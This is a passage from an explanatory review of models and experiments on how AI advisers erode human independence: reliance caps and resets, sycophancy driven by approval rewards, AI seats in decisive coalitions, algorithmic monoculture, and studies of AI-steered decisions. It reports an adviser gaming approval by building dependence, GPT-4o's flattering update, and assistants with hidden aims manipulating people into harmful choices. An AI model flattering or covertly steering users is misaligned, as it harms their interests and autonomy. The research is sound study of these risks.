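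Under this rule, reliance grows fastest at the beginning, when the person has the most independence left to lose. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment that loosely fits this pattern. In it, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The difference appeared early and then persisted, as the formula would predict if η and δ were both fairly large. However, this result concerns whom people want to ask for advice, not whether they follow it.

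A message can build a person's reliance on the assistant even when it recommends what she would have done anyway. For example, the assistant might send the driver down the road she already had in mind. An inspector looking for that message's effect on her behaviour would find none.

### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure in the worst case. The person chooses the best plan they can, and the adviser then sends whatever messages would damage that plan most. The value that survives is

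W(x, ε) = max over plans, min over messages, of V(x, ε),

where x is the person's situation and V is the total value they receive over time, by their own original standards. Oberman proves that W never rises as reliance grows, provided the adviser is able to recommend anything the person could have done alone.

In the simplest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she always does the hard task. If her reliance is 30 per cent and the adviser always recommends the easy task, she averages 0.7 per round. If it always recommends the hard task, she averages 1, but she is still guaranteed only 0.7, because she could not resist if the adviser switched to the easy one. This lower guarantee quantifies the complaint about unused power that Pettit's account of non-domination supports.

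The paper then divides a person's total loss since the adviser arrived into two parts, less a credit:

loss = past steering + lost guarantee − credit for real help.

Suppose someone could have secured 100 units of value alone. She sells her house on an assistant's advice, and the most she could now secure alone is 80, so past steering accounts for a loss of 20. At her present level of reliance she can guarantee only 65, which adds 15 to the loss. But the assistant is in fact helping her, and she can expect 75, which subtracts 10. Her total loss is 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, the difference between the 100 she could have secured alone and the 75 she can now expect. The loss is negative if the advice is good enough that she can expect more than 100.

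The division matters for policy because a limit imposed today can protect the guarantee but cannot give back the house.

### Why rewarding approval can favour reliance

So far nothing explains why an adviser would build reliance. Oberman's explanation is a reward for approval, such as a user's rating after each answer. In the model, the reward in each round is

r = q + αε,

where q is the approval that the content earns. The term αε is extra approval due to reliance, since a person who already defers to the adviser questions the same answer less and rates it higher. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it costs an amount c of approval now. If it raises reliance from zero to η, it then adds αη to the approval in every later round.

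Whether this pays depends on how much later rounds count. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the weight of each round relative to the one before. At γ = 0.95, approval ten rounds from now counts for about 60 per cent of approval today, and the weights of all rounds add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 20. If reliance never fades, the later gain is γαη/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to c, and allowing for fading, gives the threshold

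γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

With Oberman's values of α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, the threshold is about 0.909. At γ = 0.90 the later gain is 0.09, which is less than c, so the best policy is to answer well. At γ = 0.95 the gain is 0.19, and the best policy is to build reliance. The reward is the same in both cases, so a developer who tested the system only in short trials could miss the problem. If 5 per cent of reliance faded in each round, the threshold would rise to 0.952 and the incentive at γ = 0.95 would disappear.

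Short sessions have a similar effect if reliance returns to zero after each one. A message in the first round can then pay off only in the rounds that remain. At γ = 0.95, the later gain is 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The cost is 0.10, so the incentive is absent in the first and present in the second. In general, the incentive exists only in sessions longer than

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ, with ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ).

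The quantity ε̂ is the level of reliance at which building more stops being worthwhile when there are no resets. Here it is about 47 per cent, and τ* is about 15.6. If each message built reliance ten times as fast (η = 0.1), the incentive to build it would already exist in three-round sessions, so these figures are not a recommendation of 15 rounds.

Rewarding a model for approval has caused problems in practice at least once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed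 the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

In Oberman's model, that remedy could backfire. Giving more weight to the long term works against flattery that people like at first but later find annoying. However, it also raises γ, and some long-standing users may be satisfied partly because they no longer check the answers. A company would need to distinguish that satisfaction from satisfaction that comes from good advice.

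The evidence for the term αε is indirect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users preferred sycophantic answers, which also increased their trust and reliance. That links approval with reliance, but Oberman needs the more specific claim that a reliant person gives the same answer a higher rating.

Approval may also influence the adviser only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human judgments used to train or compare models. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result in all three sets. Training can strengthen a weak preference, though. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers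 are over-represented among high-reward answers. Settling the question would require following the same users for months to see whether their ratings of comparable answers rise with their reliance.

### A launch check, a lasting cap and a reset

The weakest safeguard Oberman compares is a single check at deployment. It certifies that reliance starts low and that no message shifts behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. The first finding goes out of date as people use the system. The second is true of every possible message, because a message works only in the rounds where the person follows it. Oberman shows that, from any starting level of reliance, the loss can exceed any level short of total if the relationship lasts long enough. In the numerical example, a system certified at zero reliance ends up at 47 per cent or more when γ is 0.95, and at 90 per cent or more when γ is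 0.99.

This result applies to one-time checks. A regulator who measured reliance every month against a fixed figure would notice the rise, and acting on it would be close to enforcing a cap.

A lasting cap keeps ε at or below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. It limits the lost guarantee to at most

ε/(1 − γ)².

Each round is worth at most 1 to the person, so all the rounds together, with later ones discounted by γ, are worth at most 1/(1 − γ). In any round, the advice diverts at most a share ε of the person's behaviour, and a diversion can at most lose them all the value still to come. The loss from one round's advice is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ), and the total discounted loss over all rounds is at most ε/(1 − γ)².

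The formula gives a meaningful guarantee only if the limit on the loss is smaller than the total, which requires ε to be below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, the total is 20. A cap of 5 per cent limits the loss to 20, which is no guarantee. A cap of 1 per cent limits it to 4, a fifth of the total.

| γ | Sum of the weights of all rounds | Cap must be below | Cap that limits the loss to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
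| 0.90 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 0.1% |

Whether these very tight caps are needed depends on whether mistakes can be undone. In the example of the hard and easy tasks, earlier rounds don't affect later ones, and with a 5 per cent cap the person loses at most 5 per cent of the value. Oberman's other example has a good state worth 1 per round and a bad state worth nothing, and a person who follows the wrong message even once stays in the bad state for ever. In that example, at γ = 0.95, a 5 per cent cap permits a loss of about 49 per cent and a 1 per cent cap a loss of 16 per cent. So the model supports strict caps for choices like selling a house or having an operation, and much looser ones for choosing dinner.

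A cap doesn't reverse past steering. With the 5 per cent cap in the second example, the chance that the person is still in the good state falls below half after 14 rounds. A cap also doesn't remove the incentive to build reliance, unless it is too low to allow even one step. An adviser rewarded for approval would still do better by raising the person's reliance to the cap.

A periodic reset, by contrast, removes the incentive if sessions are short enough, but it doesn't limit how far reliance can rise within a session. Over fifteen rounds, reliance could rise from zero to 13 per cent at η = 0.01, and to 77 per cent at η = 0.1. A person who returns to each session already trusting the system starts from a higher level. The reset can't reverse past steering either, which is a reason to have both safeguards in place from the first day.

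### Whose memory does a reset wipe?

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe that restores ε to a fixed level. But ε describes the person, and a provider can wipe only the assistant's memory.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested something close to this. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept nothing from earlier sessions, another's received summaries of them, and the third's received a profile from a survey. Advice uptake rose from session to session in all three groups, including the one whose chatbot kept nothing, and so did participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. The rise in uptake was small, at 0.08 standard deviations per session, and five days is a short time.

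If reliance carries over in this way, many short sessions add up to one long relationship and the 15-round result no longer applies. Time away from the adviser would restore independence by letting the habit fade. A provider could impose such a break only by refusing to answer, which is much harsher than clearing a chat history.

Clearing the history changes how the assistant behaves. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students and gave models memory profiles based on those conversations. Excessive agreement in personal advice rose by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect across 14 models. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate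 agreement by about 7 percentage points.

This problem may not require a full memory wipe. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for cases where a stored belief or trait, such as a user's politics, distorts an answer that should not depend on it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can decide when to use a memory as evidence, when to treat it as background and when to ignore it. An assistant that could do this would remember a user's nut allergy when suggesting recipes and disregard her opinion of a minister when explaining a law. Its answers would be less slanted, but she might rely on it more as a result.

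### Where the assumptions are weakest

A single number for reliance doesn't show which decisions a person relies on the AI for. Someone who makes 1,000 decisions a year and follows an assistant in 50 of them complies with a 5 per cent cap, even if those 50 include every decision about medicines. A regulator would need separate caps for different kinds of decision. Asking for advice and following it can also have different causes. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's overall opinion of the AI was related to whether they requested advice but not to whether they relied on it. Oberman acknowledges that the single number is a caricature.

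The formula for reliance also leaves out the quality of the advice. In the model, an adviser that is always wrong gains reliance as quickly as one that is always right. Research reviewed in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) indicates that people adjust their reliance as they watch an AI succeed or fail. Oberman omits quality deliberately, because a guarantee should hold however good or bad the advice is. This is reasonable for a guarantee, but it makes the formula a poor predictor of how much people will rely on a bad adviser.

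People in the model either obey a message or act as if they had never read it. A real driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. Oberman shows that people who can use messages this way can guarantee themselves at least as good an outcome as people who cannot, which suggests that the model overstates the danger.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a person who starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, the person voices an opinion, hears the chatbot's reply, and revises the opinion by the rules of probability. The simulation included 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Hardly any of the simulated people became 99 per cent sure of the false claim with an impartial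 chatbot, but half did when the chatbot always chose the reply that best supported the opinion they had just voiced. Restricting the chatbot to true statements or warning the person about sycophancy made this less common, but neither prevented it entirely.

The two results are compatible. Oberman's reader follows the best possible plan against the worst possible adviser, and that plan may be to ignore everything. Chandra and colleagues' simulated people have a mistaken or uncertain idea of how the chatbot selects its replies. They also never follow a recommendation, so a cap on ε would not protect them. Advice can also harm or benefit people through what they learn from it, and the model leaves out both effects.

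The assumption that skills do not decay may matter most. Oberman compares the person for ever with what they could do alone at the start, and concedes that unassisted ability declines with disuse and that neither a cap nor a reset bounds this loss. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the decline directly. A person has skill θ (theta) and delegates a share p of tasks to an AI with skill a, all between 0 and 1. The two change together:

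dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first line, skill grows with practice and decays with disuse, and Δ sets the strength of the decay. In the second, delegation rises whenever the person's expected error exceeds the AI's, at a speed set by κ. Almost every starting point leads either to full skill with no delegation or to no skill with complete delegation. With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person as skilled as the AI ends up with full skill if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and with none if they start by delegating more. With a better AI, more starting points lead to no skill and complete delegation.

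No one in this model rewards the AI for approval, so removing that incentive would not prevent the loss of skill. A reset might help if it cut delegation enough for practice to resume, but the less skill a person has left, the more delegation must be cut. In a variant where people also learn by studying the AI's work, the bad outcome is milder but remains. Like Oberman's model, this one is a sketch, and its parameters are not based on data from real users. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that long-term studies have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately but not whether they can still reason without it, so such data are scarce.

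The cap has to be set independently of the relationship it limits. If users can raise it in the settings, or the provider relaxes it when satisfaction falls, the conversations influence the cap. Oberman notes that even an independent institution consists of people who use AI themselves, and claims a guarantee only for one relationship at a time. No one can directly control how often a person takes advice, so the surest way to keep reliance below 5 per cent is to limit access, by letting the assistant advise on fewer than one decision in twenty.

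### The price in advice and continuity

Such a cap would lose most of the assistant's benefit. Take the earlier person who is right 70 per cent of the time, with an assistant that is right 85 per cent of the time. Always following the assistant would give them about 850 right answers out of 1,000. If they could use it on only 5 per cent of questions, chosen at random, they would get about 708. Even if they saved all 50 uses for questions where they were wrong and the assistant was right, they would get only 750. Oberman recognises that a cap limits helpful influence along with harmful influence.

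A reset takes away continuity, which would most hurt people with complicated problems. Someone managing diabetes or a long dispute with a landlord would have to explain the situation again every 15 exchanges, and might leave out an important detail.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify for irreversible choices, which are rare enough that a person could get a second opinion from a human on each one.

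## Mathematical models of groups and of many people using the same AI

Oberman's model covers one person and one adviser. But committees and parliaments decide jointly, and thousands of people who never meet may take advice from the same AI. The mathematics of voting can describe how AI gains power inside a group. Separate research covers algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same or similar AI models, so their errors and leanings coincide.

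### Who can settle a vote

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) applies social choice theory to groups that include AI systems. Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. In a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

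Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. How AI enters the decision determines which of these change. Suppose a committee that awards research grants shrinks from five people to three because software has taken over much of the work. Two people can now settle a vote, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, but every member is still human.

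If AI systems take over seats instead, a coalition still needs three members, and its composition changes:

| AI members out of five | Minimal coalitions with no AI | Mixed | With no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, all ten coalitions include a human, but the three people can act without AI support only if they all agree. With three AI members, one coalition has no humans, and the two remaining people can't decide anything by themselves. The average number of humans in a coalition falls by 0.6 with each seat that goes to an AI, but the number of AI-only coalitions rises from zero to one, four and then ten as AI membership grows from two to five. An institution that reported only the human share of seats would miss this acceleration.

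The table treats the AI members as independent, but they may not be. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate AI agents at first, so that a few decision-makers in effect replace millions. If the committee's two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they win whenever at least one of the three humans votes with them. When each human is equally likely to vote either way, the pair is on the winning side 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for an ordinary member of a committee of five independent voters. A count of coalitions should therefore treat the copies as one member with two votes.

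### When every vote stays human

Agenda control is harder to measure by counting coalitions. Suppose five people hire a colleague from 200 applicants, and software first reduces the 200 to a shortlist of three. Any three of the five can still settle the vote, so the minimal coalitions are the same as before, but even all five together cannot hire any of the other 197 applicants.

The metrics can capture the software's role only if the analyst redefines the decision to include all 200 applicants and treats the software as a participant. A successful applicant then needs the software's approval as well as three human votes, so the software belongs to every minimal coalition and has a veto. The analyst needs a record of the rejected applicants to make this calculation. Moon and Boudreaux recommend benchmarks that measure when AI shapes the alternatives people see, so they don't consider a count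 of voters sufficient.

Software can also control an outcome without removing any option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the classic example of three people who rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Suppose an assistant schedules a vote between two of the options, then a vote between the winner and the third. The option that enters last always wins, so the assistant can pick the winner by choosing the order, even though people cast all the votes and vote honestly. The order matters only because the majority preferences form a cycle. If two of the three people had the same favourite, it would win in any order.

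A count of formal votes can also overstate an AI's influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a committee member with no preferences of his own who adopts those of whoever sits next to him. On a committee of three, his vote and his neighbour's make a majority, so the outcome always agrees with him and he meets the technical definition of a dictator. An AI member that copied the chair would look just as powerful, although it would be voting for the chair's preferences. The count also includes people who sign whatever the software recommends, which is one reason to track override rates as well.

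### The end state and the way back

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of human agency ends in a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Each member can then block any decision, and nobody outside the coalition can affect one. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described similar arrangements in 1969 and called them liberum veto oligarchies; a dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. We can infer little about AI from this structure alone, because a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury. The end state is alarming when the coalition is small, consists of AI systems and decides matters that people used to decide.

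Writing for RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control from AI systems. The systems would have to choose to give it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

Of these, only the need for the AI systems' consent follows from the voting structure. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies the general problem. A voting rule is self-maintaining if no alternative can defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself. In practice, changing a voting rule often requires a different body or a stricter rule. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) notes that an ordinary American law needs a simple majority in both chambers of Congress, while a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the state legislatures.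 A city council could likewise abolish a grants committee that AI members controlled. That remedy would fail if AI systems also controlled the council, or if nobody in the city was still able to judge a grant application.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a whole community might lose such abilities. A good decision combines general knowledge, which the community shares, with knowledge of one's own circumstances. A farmer who works out when to plant also adds a little to what the village knows about its soil and weather. If an AI system tells each farmer when to plant, farmers have less reason to learn, and the village's knowledge shrinks. According to a summary of the model by the MIT Stone Center, modestly accurate AI can benefit people overall, but with very accurate AI agents the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit,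 and there can be a tipping point. Huang and Vishnoi's model of individual skill has a similar threshold, but in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model each person's learning also helps their neighbours, so people who consider only themselves will learn too little. The danger would be smaller if AI systems added to the shared knowledge themselves and people could still understand it.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test their "reversibility capacity", meaning whether they could restore human decision-making. They would need to keep enough expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating together to do so. A hospital could test this by switching off its triage software for a day and checking how quickly and accurately the nurses rank the patients. Their other recommendations are to evaluate how new AI systems affect human decision-making, to monitor the composition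 of decisive coalitions over time, and to consider human participation thresholds in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. In June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" for governments, companies and researchers.

In a committee of three AI members and two people, a human participation threshold of one person stops the AI members from passing a decision on their own. But if the three AI members are copies of one model, they only have to persuade the person who is easier to convince. If the threshold is two people, each person has a veto, but they still can't pass anything without an AI vote. A threshold can therefore let people block decisions, but to make decisions without AI support, they would need a majority of the seats or a right to overrule the committee.

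Moon and Boudreaux give no general figure, because they think a threshold should depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each area. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in The Washington Stand, a Christian advocacy group's news site, calls on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, to set enforceable minimums. RAND's milder proposal was that the institute could include coalition composition among its measures of AI risk. Even an enforceable threshold would not limit agenda control, since the hiring panel with the three-person shortlist already consists entirely of people.

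### One model, many refusals

Concentration can also arise when the decision-makers never meet. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, 10 in every 1,000 sound applicants get no offer from either lender. If the lenders share one model and so refuse the same applicants, 100 in every 1,000 get no offer.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this arithmetic holds only where an organisation accepts everyone above a fixed score. Hiring usually works differently because vacancies are limited. If three people apply to two firms with one vacancy each, one person goes without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If all rankings are equally likely, each applicant's chance of missing out is one third in both cases. Lending is closer to the fixed-score case, since a bank can often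 make another loan when another sound applicant appears.

Counting how many people miss out each time doesn't show whether they are the same people. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, an American who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Other people presumably got those jobs, so just as many people may have been employed, but Behm had no employer left to try.

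Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can be more or less likely than a mixture of algorithms to shut out an entire social group, depending on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm ranks some group or other at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still can through an unlucky combination of choices. A single algorithm is also easier to inspect for discrimination. They think a stronger objection to sharing an algorithm is that it wastes information.

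### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, were the first to state the information objection precisely. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

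Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. In one of the standard models of ranking errors that the paper uses, the Mallows model, the average values of the people hired are:

| | First firm to hire | Second firm to hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human evaluators | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
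| One shared algorithm | 1.478 | 1.000 | 2.478 |

The first firm gains from the algorithm's accuracy, but the second firm loses slightly more than the first gains. The second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator might have noticed a good candidate whom the algorithm had ranked last. Neither firm does better by dropping the algorithm alone. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm averages 1.239 by using it too and 1.227 by keeping its own evaluator. Each would average 1.241 if both kept their evaluators.

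Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, whatever the accuracy of the human evaluators, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. For the first, let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates whom π places first and second. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

One condition is that a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second, even when the two rankings disagree about who is best. The other is that the firm hiring second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm was then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

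The theorem doesn't imply that every better algorithm does harm. In the example, the algorithm does harm only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. The firms would not both adopt a less accurate algorithm, and a more accurate one would raise the total. Within this range, the loss is always under 1 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4 per cent, and one with three firms where the average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference.

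The 2021 paper left open how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, of the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit for any number of firms and sources of advice. When no firm can gain by changing its own source, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof compares these hires with those in the best arrangement. If other firms have already hired candidates worth half the best total, the bound holds. Otherwise, candidates worth at least half that total are still available to the firms that would have hired them, and those firms could do as well by switching advice. Since they can't gain by switching, they must already be doing at least that well on average.

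A loss of half is the worst case, but it is still large. The proof also assumes that each source is more likely to rank the better of two candidates higher than lower, and that no candidate has a negative value. An algorithm that marks down everyone who has taken a career break can violate the first assumption, and if the violation is severe enough, the possible loss has no fixed limit. So these models give little reason to fear a shared algorithm whose errors are random, but much more reason to fear one with a systematic bias.

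### Different companies, similar mistakes

Having organisations use models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any direct link between the two models.

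Models from the same company made more similar errors than models from different companies. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Competition to build the most accurate model may therefore make rival models more alike.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of monoculture assumes a baseline for how often independent models would agree, and depends on which models and questions a researcher includes. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, which 80 per cent of mistaken models choose, and two implausible ones, which 10 per cent choose each. Two mistaken models that answered independently would then agree 66 per cent of the time, more than the 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues observed. The high rate they observed therefore doesn't prove that the models copied one another or learned from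 the same data. For an applicant whom two models reject, the reason they agree matters less than the fact that they do.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. Developers could in principle offer models that differ in this way without giving up accuracy, although it's unclear what would lead them to do so.

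Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models, the newest from late 2024. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, around 20 per cent got none. When all firms used the same model, 75 per cent got none, because every firm interviewed the same quarter. Variety therefore helped a great deal, but the firms' choices were still far from independent. Some of the 20 per cent were presumably unsuited to the job, so the models' agreement about them was not a mistake.

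Sharing a model also had benefits in the simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work under a shared model got jobs they liked better, because the same few people received many offers and could choose among them. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. Sharing a model reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Firms did best with the latest models from different companies, which were more accurate but more alike than a random selection of models.

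### Why several providers may not be enough

A regulator might hope to reduce the concentration of influence by dividing the market. Five providers with equal shares have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000, compared with 10,000 for a monopoly. But if their errors are correlated, people who consult all five get fewer than five independent opinions. When n equally accurate advisers have errors with an average correlation of ρ (rho), averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging

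n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the résumé test by Kim and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. At that level, five providers are worth about 1.4 independent advisers, and no number of providers would be worth more than about 1.5. The true correlation may be lower, because the researchers measured every model's error against the same human rating, so a mistake in the rating would look like an error that the models shared.

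Dividing the market still limits how many people any one company could deliberately mislead. To find errors that the providers share, a regulator would have to give them all the same cases and check whether they reject the same applicants or their answers lean the same way. Kim and colleagues suggest that public leaderboards should track such correlations, which would require little new data because they already test many models on the same questions.

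A single provider could also offer more variety than several similar ones. Hedden and Raghavan show that one system combining many different algorithms can make decisions at least as good as those of the separate algorithms, and often better, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it. Under a cap on market share, such a system would count as the most concentrated arrangement possible, even though its errors would not be concentrated. Control would be, however, because the system's owner could change all the advice at once.

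## Experiments on how far AI changes people's decisions

Researchers can use mathematical models to work out what would happen if people followed an AI's advice to a given degree, but they need experiments to measure how far people do follow it. Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the AI, so researchers randomly assign some people to an AI that pushes in a particular direction and others to a comparison group with a neutral AI or none. In a large sample, the groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them measures the AI's effect. That measurement covers only the exposure the researchers arranged, usually one conversation on a subject they chose.

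### Steering a personal choice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant with a hidden aim could lead people to choose badly. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be cheap but need a subscription that took the buyer over budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

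One group talked to a neutral assistant. In another group, the assistant had instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and in the last it also had a list of psychological tactics. All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and knew the participant's personality traits. The percentages of decisions that moved in each direction were:

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
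| Financial, towards harm | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Financial, towards the best option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Emotional, towards harm | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional, towards the best option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, but the gap is still large, with 35.8 per cent moving towards harm in the neutral group and 62.3 per cent with the hidden aim. The tactics did not increase the harmful shifts, so a few lines of instructions were enough, and a deployer could write them without retraining the model or knowing any psychology.

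In the financial situations, 87 per cent of participants whose assistant had only the hidden aim found the assistant helpful, and 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Among those whose assistant also had the list of tactics, 29 per cent mentioned such signs, so the list may have made the assistant's ulterior motive easier to notice without making the assistant more effective.

These results probably exaggerate how often an assistant would talk someone out of a good purchase. They count a move from one harmful option to another as a shift towards harm. The products also had no brands, participants spent no money, and they had only a short description to weigh against the assistant's arguments. Sabour and colleagues did not check whether the new preferences lasted.

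### Hiring with a biased recommendation

Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe a hiring experiment in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (full paper: *No Thoughts Just AI*). The experiment gives little support to the idea that people resist bad advice better when they decide on behalf of an organisation and judging candidates is their whole task. More than 500 people selected the best set of candidates for one of 16 occupations, either without AI or with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Some recommendations were random among equally qualified candidates. Others favoured candidates by race, either in line with common stereotypes about who does which job or against them.

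Without AI, participants chose a mostly white set of candidates 49.3 per cent of the time and a mostly non-white set 50.7 per cent of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, they chose a mostly white set 90.4 per cent of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates, they chose a mostly non-white set 90.7 per cent of the time. The AI shifted choices about as far against stereotypes as in line with them, so participants were not just using it as an excuse to act on prejudices they already had.

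About half of the decisions would have matched the AI's preference anyway, so the biased recommendations changed a net total of about 41 decisions in 100. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, the recommendations reversed roughly four in five of the decisions that would have gone against the AI.

This matters for algorithmic monoculture because a human reviewer at each firm is supposed to stop a shared model's bias from spreading. Suppose two employers each leave the final choice to a recruiter, and the recruiters have no contact with each other. At the rates in the experiment, both would choose a mostly white set of candidates about 24 per cent of the time without AI, and about 82 per cent of the time with the same biased recommendations.

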